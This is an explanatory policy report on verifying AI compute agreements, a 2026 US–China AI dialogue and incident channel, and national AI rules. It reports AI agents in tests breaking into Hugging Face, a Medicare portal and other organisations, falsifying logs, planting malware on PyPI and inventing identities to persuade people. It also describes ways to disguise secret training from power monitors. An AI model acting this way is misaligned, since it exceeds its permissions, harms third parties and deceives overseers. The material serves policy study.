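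Inspectors who rerun declared work can catch false declarations, but not work that the operator leaves out. To help find such omissions, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a gateway for every cable that leaves a data centre. It would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectors, while the operator kept the data. Inspectors could later pick some hashes and require the operator to use the jointly guarded centre to account for the traffic behind them. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

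A passive splitter would divert some of the light in the fibre that carries the hashes, so the operator could confirm that nothing else was leaving. Neither side would have to trust the other's processors. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the gateway, though they think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The gateway would not prevent secret training, but it would make the finished model hard to send out. Someone could still carry the model out on a disk, so guards would have to watch the building. An operator could also use the model inside the building, as long as its answers passed for ordinary traffic.

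### What power readings can show

During training, AI chips calculate together, exchange results and start again, about once a second in a large run. Serving customers produces a less regular pattern. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, looked for this difference in the readings of power, temperature and memory use that Nvidia chips already provide. Their program distinguished training from other work 98.2% of the time on nine types of chip, but its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% when training was disguised in the ways hardest to detect. The readings are also reported by the operator's software, so an operator could cheat by replaying old ones.

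Inspectors can avoid that weakness by using their own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their program classified 97% of the workloads correctly, including those of models it had not seen. They then disguised training in four ways. The most successful disguise inserted brief updates to a small set of weights into ordinary customer work. A program not trained on this disguise caught it 48–88% of the time. After they trained it to look for a short dip in power at each update, it caught the disguise at least 98% of the time. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

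In November 2026, Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tested a monitor that learned only what permitted work looks like and flagged everything else. Over a day of recordings from one H200, it caught all 188 hidden bursts of training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in nearly nine hours of permitted work. Its weakness is that inspectors must first record the permitted work on the operator's own chip. When Kimpson mixed 90 seconds of training into the recordings used to set the alarm level, the monitor completely missed one kind of disguised training and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

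One meter on a building's power supply would be much simpler than a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated such a meter. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms 1% of the time. The most effective disguise was to vary the amount of work between updates drastically. This concealed up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the meter still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, disguised training also needed 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. Nobody has yet repeated these findings at a real data centre, and other machines with a similar power cycle could set off the alarm.

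Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place. The energy that an operation uses depends on the chip's voltage, the numbers and their format, all of which the operator controls. Suppose that the declared work occupies half of a machine's capacity, and that each operation could plausibly use between 1 and 1.5 units of energy. The operator could run the declared work at 1 unit and spend the difference on secret operations. If those also cost 1 unit each, the hidden work would come to

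0.5 × (1.5 − 1) / 1 = 25%

of the machine's capacity, and the meter reading would still look honest.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the same three researchers measured how much hidden work power readings could miss on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of capacity (this can exceed 100% because secret work may use a faster number format). One schedule they tried hid at least 41%. When they assumed inspectors could also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the most that could be hidden fell to 5.9%, which is still equivalent to about 1,700 chips in a data centre with 29,000.

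A power meter is better suited to checking that a site serves customers without training models than to checking a cap on total operations. Checking sites that are allowed to train models would also require recomputation or on-chip records.

### The cases that remain hard

Small clusters are already a problem. About 1,200 H100s could train a model like Kimi K2 Thinking in 100 days while drawing little more than 1 MW, too little to stand out in a satellite image. A developer could also divide a run of 10²⁶ operations among 30 such sites. Distance slows training because the chips have to exchange large amounts of data, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that methods needing less communication are making it easier to split a run across sites. A register would still cover the chips wherever they were. Shavit's random sampling would also work, as long as inspectors treated all the chips in a country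 as one pool instead of auditing each company separately.

Developers can also improve a model after its main training. MIRI's draft separately limits this work to 10²³ operations, which 29 H100s could perform in 100 days. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from the best ones, so much of the work resembles serving customers and may be harder to spot in power readings. Letting a model think for longer or giving it better tools can make it more capable without any training. To check for these gains, the two sides would have to test the finished model's capabilities. Baker and colleagues think it is possible in principle to prove that the tested model is the one a company uses, without revealing the weights.

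Checks on registered chips will not find copies of an open-weight model run on other computers. A rule that companies must test a model before publishing it would be easier to verify than most, because publication is visible to everyone. If weights appeared without an agreed test result, the other side would know the same day. The rule would not cover models that a company kept to itself.

Secret military sites are the hardest case, because neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors inside, and each has the resources to hide a site well. The two governments could leave declared military sites uninspected but limit how many chips each country may deliver to them. A site with 2,900 H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, or about 3.7 × 10²⁵ in a year. The limit would cover only chips on the register, not any that a country had hidden before the agreement, smuggled in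 or made in an undeclared factory.

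## May–September 2026: agent incidents, two summits and an incident channel

The two governments have adopted none of these checks. In 2026 they agreed to discuss AI's risks and to warn each other of accidents, neither of which requires inspectors. They took the first step in Beijing in May. Over the summer it became known that American companies' AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computers, and by September the US government was asking for a warning channel as well as talks.

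### One summit, one announcement

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. American media had reported that the leaders would discuss unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors such as criminals, according to The Wire China. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported.

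Washington made no matching announcement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit described it as a set of "historic deals" for American workers, farmers and industry. The Asia Society took the difference as an early sign that the two bureaucracies were not equally ready. Trade and investment each got a standing board, but CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* noted that the boards left AI and advanced chips "outside the room".

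Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing", but then said he wanted some anyway. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the United States and China would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from obtaining the most powerful models. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reprints both interviews.

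Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, according to AI Safety in China, but they took about 18 weeks to begin. He was leading them because the idea had come out of the trade negotiations, and the Asia Society warned that his small staff would struggle to coordinate all the agencies that wanted to take part. Researchers at Shanghai's Fudan University saw an advantage in using the trade teams, which already met regularly, but expected those teams to raise export controls. No meeting had taken place by early September. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks while incidents multiplied.

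### Break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic agents

The largest of those incidents began on 11 July, when AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could hack, and each was supposed to work in isolation. A later investigation by METR, a research group that tests frontier models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents also falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited by the American broadcaster VOA.

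The attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that the agents were probably its own.

On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach on 10 September, 84 days later.

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as far back as April. One model, Mythos 5, had put malicious software on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and 15 systems had run it, Anadolu Agency reported. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

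Bessent's May protocol would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face or the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, because it was meant to keep models away from criminals, and in these cases the developers themselves were running the agents. By September his agenda was wider. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he wanted protocols for uncontrollable agents and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities. Unexpected behaviour had reportedly been on the agenda in May too, so the incidents probably raised the priority of a subject already under discussion.

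### Two texts from Washington

On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, spent eight hours with Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么* (2026), a column on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Chips were not on the agenda, although the Fudan researchers had expected them to be. On 8 September American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation, but the talks still went ahead.

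Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before the visit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, however, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

Each government published its own account of the results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, which puts AI seventh of eight points.

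| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Status of the talks** | The countries "established" them | The sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| **Name** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | The same, for AI |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Channel** | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" |
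| **Choice of term** | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The first five lines match more closely than most pairs of readouts do, so officials must have worked from a common draft. The difference over status is smaller than it looks. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that He and Bessent would set up the dialogue under the existing trade consultations and had already held a first session, which explains why both texts refer to the "next" exchange. The ministry's deadline was the end of November, which would satisfy either version. The Chinese-language list, in etnet's *【習特會】中美達成八點成果共識* (2026), leaves out the word "bilateral" before "channel", but this doesn't seem to change the meaning, since the sentence concerns only two countries.

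The arrangement ties the AI talks to the trade relationship, which gives the talks senior officials with direct access to both leaders and a calendar of meetings that both sides want to keep. But if the tariff truce collapsed, the same officials would be fighting over tariffs, and the AI dialogue could stop along with the other talks.

The omissions are more serious than the differences. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* pointed out that neither government explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which office would use it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had said what kind of notice each side would give the other.

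Trump said the day after the visit that he did not want to "integrate" American and Chinese AI work while the United States was ahead, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Guo said two days later that China saw the dialogue as a path towards AI that benefits everyone, with the United Nations at the centre of AI governance.

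Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks these limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. He still sees the talks as a way for the two governments to understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the realistic first goal was to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* similarly proposes a gradual process that ends with red lines and limits on releasing models, with export controls discussed separately.

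### The name "super intelligence"

On 22 September Trump announced that his administration would call AI "super intelligence" in official communications, saying that the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. After his talks with Xi he wrote that Xi had seemed to like the name. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied Xi's reaction, according to The Straits Times' *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesperson, asked about the new term in the American text, said that China respected the American choice and that all parties could talk further and seek consensus as AI develops. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order to replace the old term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order.

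Trump also said that he and Xi had spent relatively little time on AI, and most of that time discussing what to call it. The dispute is harmless if both sides mean the same systems. But an official who took "SI incident" to mean one involving AI far beyond human ability, the older sense of the term, could conclude that none had ever happened. The channel therefore needs a written list of the systems and events it covers, whatever the two sides call them.

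### What should trigger a warning

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The American proposal of 20 September was about threats to national security. The three tests would sort the same incidents differently:

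| Incident | Unauthorised access in either country | Serious physical or economic harm | Threat to national security |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack on Hugging Face** | Yes | Probably not | Arguable |
| **Breach of the Medicare portal** | No, because it was in Australia | Probably not | Arguable for Australia, but not for China |
| **Accidental shutdown of a Chinese hospital by an American agent** | Yes | Yes | Probably |

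Unauthorised access is the easiest of these to establish because it can be checked against records, but using it as the test would produce many trivial messages. A test based on harm would filter those out, but damage can take weeks to appear, so the warning might come too late to limit it. The national security test depends on someone's opinion, and Huxiu's columnist thinks the main open question is whose opinion would count. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had already said in May that China would not accept risk frameworks that the United States defined alone.

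Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes incidents caused by accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The country the agent came from may soon know which kind occurred, but the affected country usually will not, so the channel has to handle both.

One workable rule would require a warning when an AI system run from one country has entered a computer in the other without permission and can still act there, or has disrupted a service that people depend on. It would also require a warning when an agent has escaped its operator's control and could reach the other country. Other reports would be voluntary. For example, neither government would have to report a breach of an Australian portal unless the agent was still outside its operator's control and could reach the other country.

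The threshold for sending a message has to be high enough to keep the channel usable. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had recorded 1,664 cases of AI escaping control by August, 306 of them in July, according to Huxiu. At July's rate, reporting every case would mean about ten messages a day, and officials would soon stop reading them carefully.

A government deciding for itself would set the threshold too high. Suppose that a warning costs the sender *C*, in embarrassment and lost secrets. There is a probability *p* that the incident is serious, in which case the warning saves the receiver *R* and the sender *S*, perhaps by preventing retaliation for an attack it never ordered. The sender gains from giving the warning only if

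*pS* > *C*

but the two countries together gain whenever

*p*(*S* + *R*) > *C*

If *C* is 1, *S* is 4 and *R* is 20, the sender warns only if it is more than 25% sure that the incident is serious, although a warning would be worth sending above about 4%. A fixed rule can close that gap if each country expects to receive warnings about as often as it sends them. The known breaches in the summer of 2026 all involved American models, so Washington would have done most of the reporting. It may be less willing to accept a low threshold without some assurance that Chinese companies' incidents would come to light too.

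### How a warning would travel

Triolo points out that an incident channel would first require both governments to make the major developers report serious incidents at home. For the channel between states to be fast, the reporting deadline should run from when a company suspects a breach, not from when it finishes investigating. A first report could be a few lines long and due within 24 hours, with corrections to follow.

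Companies should also be required to look for incidents. The Hugging Face agents falsified logs, so a developer should record its agents' outside connections on a separate system that the agents cannot alter. The rules should let victims and outside testers report too, because they may notice a breach before the developer does.

A national office would then decide whether the report meets the threshold. Triolo expects this to need dedicated technical staff, either in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Neither country has an obvious agency to house them. In the United States, CAISI knows the models best but is not a regulator. The National Security Agency has more authority and technical skill but is a spy agency, which the Asia Society considers an awkward choice for early talks with China. In China, several ministries share responsibility for AI, and none is clearly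 in charge of judging frontier models. The office needs engineers on duty at all hours who can question a company, and an official working alongside them who is authorized to contact the other government, but it does not have to be the best evaluator in the country.

Most incidents could stay at that level. Sisson says both leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, so the duty officers need a list of cases to escalate immediately.

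For the content of the message the two governments could borrow from nuclear safety. The Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 only after Swedish instruments had picked up the radiation two days later. That autumn governments adopted a convention on early notification, to which both the United States and China are parties. It requires a state to give the time, place and nature of an accident, its likely cause and the measures taken. An AI version could contain:

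- when the incident began, and whether the agent is still active
- the systems it has entered or tried to enter
- internet addresses, account names and file fingerprints that the receiver can search for in its own records
- what the developer has done to stop the agent
- how sure the sender is of each point, and when it will write again

The receiver does not need the model's weights, its training methods or the purpose of the test. The hardest decision is how much to disclose about the weakness the agent exploited. If an agent got in through an unknown flaw in widely used software, a full description would help the receiver defend its hospitals, but it would also give its hackers a new way to attack. The sender could identify the affected product, suggest a temporary defence and withhold the details until the manufacturer had released a fix. Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends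 on how well it protects this kind of sensitive information.

Each office must also be sure that a message is genuine. Agents have invented identities, and a forged warning could lead a government to shut down a healthy network or search for a nonexistent attack. Digital signatures would solve most of this problem. Officials from each side would create a pair of linked keys, keep the private key on a device with no internet connection and give the public key to their counterparts in person. The sender would sign each message with the private key, and anyone with the public key could detect a forgery or any alteration. Including a serial number and the time in each message would stop an intruder from reusing an old one. For the gravest warnings, the receiver could also call back on a separate line.

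A signature shows who sent a message, but the receiver still has to investigate whether the message is true. The receiver's duty officer should acknowledge it quickly, perhaps within an hour, without commenting on the substance. This works only if the officer is allowed to reply before the leadership has taken a position, as the unanswered calls in 2001 showed. The receiving office would then alert whoever runs the threatened systems, preserve the evidence and send back a first finding within a day. Both sides would keep communicating until they agreed that the agent had stopped.

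### Hugging Face and Medicare as test cases

In the Hugging Face case, the delay occurred because nobody knew whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face had evidence of the break-in by 16 July at the latest, and OpenAI had records of its test, but nobody connected the two for at least four days. If each country could use the channel only to report attacks by its own companies' agents, American officials could not have reported this one before 20 July, because OpenAI did not know it had made the attack.

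If the same agents had broken into a company in Shanghai, Chinese investigators would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders, perhaps working from American computers, and a government operation would have been a natural explanation. If the channel had also allowed questions, Beijing could have sent the attackers' internet addresses and asked whether an American developer was running a test. The American office would have passed the addresses to the few companies capable of running one, and each could have checked its records within hours. If Beijing had asked on 16 July, OpenAI might have found the answer the same day.

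Washington's first reply would still have been that it did not know, and Beijing might well have taken that for a lie. But a prompt reply that sets a deadline for the next one gives the Chinese leadership a reason to wait before retaliating, and in this case the wait would have been hours rather than days.

The Medicare breach is a different problem because the United States and Australia are close allies that share intelligence every day, so they did not lack a line of communication. Most of the delay probably arose inside OpenAI, before either government had anything to pass on. How much a reporting rule would have helped depends on when the company noticed the breach. A 24-hour deadline would have reduced the 84 days to 11 if OpenAI noticed on the tenth day, but only to 81 if it noticed on the eightieth.

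A duty to search would have been more useful. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked another company, and 52 of the 84 days came after that. If developers had been required to review all their agents' outside connections within two weeks of such a discovery, and OpenAI had kept adequate records, it would have found the Medicare breach by 3 August. Australia could then have heard of it five weeks earlier.

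A US–China channel would have changed little for Australia, but it might have helped China. If Washington had chosen to pass on a voluntary report in August that an agent had entered a government portal, Chinese officials could have searched their own portals for the same traces. Countries outside the arrangement would need their own way to receive the warnings, which the September texts do not provide.

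### False alarms, blame and silence

During the conflict between the United States and Iran in spring 2026, American special operations analysts used a chatbot, not an agent, to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN published this account on 18 September, citing four sources, according to Huxiu. The Pentagon declined to comment, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

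Huxiu's columnist suggests that the story led to the incident channel, since the New York talks opened two days later. The timing is weak evidence, because Bessent had been promising AI protocols since May and neither government has linked the two. The channel would not have stopped the boarding, because commanders who believe a ship is carrying nuclear parts do not ask its home government first. But if the troops had gone aboard, an immediate admission through it that the intelligence came from faulty software could have kept Beijing from treating the raid as a deliberate provocation.

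A case like this would concern both the incident channel and a separate military arrangement. The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) noted that the Chinese statement gave few details. Unless the two offices share information, officials on the military line could be discussing a confrontation while the engineers who could explain it were available only through the incident channel.

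The channel can also create false alarms. Suppose 300 incidents occur in a month and three deserve a warning. If the office catches 90% of the serious ones and wrongly passes on 2% of the others, it will send about three justified warnings and six unjustified ones. Cutting the error rate to 0.5% would reduce the unjustified warnings to one or two. The remaining errors would do less harm if the office stated how confident it was in each message and quickly withdrew mistaken warnings.

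Fear of blame gives both governments a reason to keep quiet. The US might blacklist a Chinese company that admitted one of its agents had escaped, and Chinese newspapers might present an American admission as proof of recklessness. The two sides could agree that a warning is not an admission of legal responsibility, and that neither will publish it or use it to justify sanctions. They could not sensibly extend that protection to deliberate attacks.

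Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, worry that a government could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a state that had ordered an attack could use the channel to blame a runaway agent. The receiver should therefore expect evidence with any claim of an accident, such as the developer's name, a record of the agent's actions that matches what the victim saw, and proof that the agent has stopped. A series of incidents at missile bases would not be believable as accidents, though a single one at a hospital would be.

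US–China hotlines have suffered most from silence. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful during periods of tension, but China has cut off contact before to show displeasure. If the two offices exchanged a signed test message every day and a short report every month, even when there were no incidents, they could notice a missing message within hours. A government that wanted to withhold a warning would then have to stop replying or sign a false report. The routine would also give the duty officers some practice before the first real emergency.

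## Autumn 2026: the national rules and international bodies in place

In December 2026, no federal AI law required American companies to tell Washington about an escaped AI agent. California gave developers 15 days to report to a state office, while China gave network operators four hours or less to report a serious incident. A president can promise abroad only what his government can require at home, and the two governments have different gaps in what they can require. American officials have good tests for dangerous abilities but cannot require their use. Chinese officials can keep a chatbot off the market, but they mostly use that power to control what it says.

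### Voluntary testing in the United States

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, tests the leading American models before their public release. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so all five major developers take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers can't measure how much a model could reveal about nerve agents, for example, if safeguards block its answers.

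CAISI depends entirely on companies' consent because it cannot compel them to submit a model or delay a release. No statute establishes it, so a future commerce secretary could close it without asking Congress. Its leadership has also been unstable. Tom's Hardware reports that one director lost the job after four days, amid White House concern about his ties to Anthropic.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a separate procedure for models with advanced hacking abilities. Agencies create a classified set of cyber tests and choose a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency designates any model above it a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government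 choose together. Participation is voluntary, and the order authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the cut to 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. Thirty days may well be enough for a cyber test, since CAISI and its British counterpart published their findings on Kimi K3 a week after its release. It could take longer to study how an agent behaves over long tasks, or whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the order's tests do not cover those dangers.

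Officials finished the framework for this procedure by the 1 August deadline. On 3 August, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

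Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could train their models to pass a published test. The reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear. While the procedure is secret, an American negotiator who asked China to test its models before release could not show Chinese officials what American companies do.

### The White House Accord

Four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists the four layers of control that the companies promised:

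1. Controls that monitor a model during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor that makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* notes that the text allows that the measures could eventually become law.

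The outside auditor is probably the most useful of the four layers, since many of these companies already had internal safety teams. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord neither provides for a government-appointed auditor nor sets a common way of testing. So two companies could pass audits of very different strictness. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which carries an antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to "pace" development.

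The Accord also does little to support the incident channel with China. The internal team and the auditor report to the board, and none of the four layers requires the company to tell the government about an incident. Microsoft, which lets CAISI test its models, did not sign.

A company that broke its word might still face consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive consumers. The FTC could punish a developer for advertising an audit it had never commissioned, but it could not use the Accord to force a company to accept an audit.

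On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the FTC and two other officials. Trump has given it no stated role in enforcing the Accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, and he has ruled out federal regulation of AI.

The force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the force is also expected to examine how companies and agencies now report AI-related hacks and how the government could respond better with its existing powers. The United States had agreed to warn China about incidents before working out how its own officials would learn of them.

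### What the states require

The binding American rules for frontier developers come from the states. California's transparency act, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

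New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for a report. Its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring safety audits.

California is also addressing the quality of AI auditors, because a company that pays for its own audit can choose a lenient firm. New state laws create a process for validating auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. SB 813, part of this effort, began in 2025 as a plan for the state to approve private organisations that would certify AI models.

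These laws may not cover the kind of incident that worried both governments in 2026. Under SB 53, developers must report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, but they did falsify logs, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack only if the deception showed such a risk. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal might not have had to be reported.

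Reports under SB 53 go to California's Office of Emergency Services. That office may pass them to the federal government but doesn't have to, so a warning to Beijing could depend on a state official's decision to contact Washington.

### The fight over pre-emption

Many Republicans and AI companies want Congress to pre-empt these state laws, which means replacing them with a single national rule. They argue that no developer should have to follow 50 different sets of requirements. Opponents fear that Congress will cancel the only binding rules and put little in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

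Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some of its $42.5 billion in broadband funds from states with AI laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported that the Justice Department also joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, which only Congress or a court can set aside.

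In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a 269-page draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI, though states could still regulate how people use it. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also have given CAISI a basis in law and $300 million over three years. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft's deadlines for incident reports were 15 days and 24 hours, like California's, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

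The sponsors split the draft into separate bills. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with Trahan among the co-sponsors. It would require risk management plans, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a combined package. None of the 11 related bills that had passed committee had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Trahan's office said that the federal rules would take over the area now covered by the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

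After the midterm elections, Trahan began rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, leaving states free to set stricter rules. The June draft would have stopped them from adding their own rules on development. Trahan's changes would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* (2026) explains that a Senate draft by the Republican Marsha Blackburn takes a position in between, overriding state law only where it conflicts with federal law.

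One advantage of a federal law for an agreement with China is that it would bind developers in every state, including those with no AI safety law. But the audit and transparency rules in the June draft would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, and an agreement that relied on them could then have lost its legal basis.

Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must start again. The Democrats will then hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto by Trump. Some businesses may help to win those votes. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reporting and a government power to halt the deployment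 of catastrophically risky models.

### Permission to launch in China

Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China has had to complete a safety assessment and register with the internet regulator if the service could influence public opinion. In practice, the requirement covers the leading chatbots. The regulator had registered more than 600 services by late 2025.

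The national standard for the assessment lists 31 risks, most of them about content, such as threats to national unity, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions, picks at least 1,000 at random and must get acceptable answers to 90% of them. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones, so a company cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

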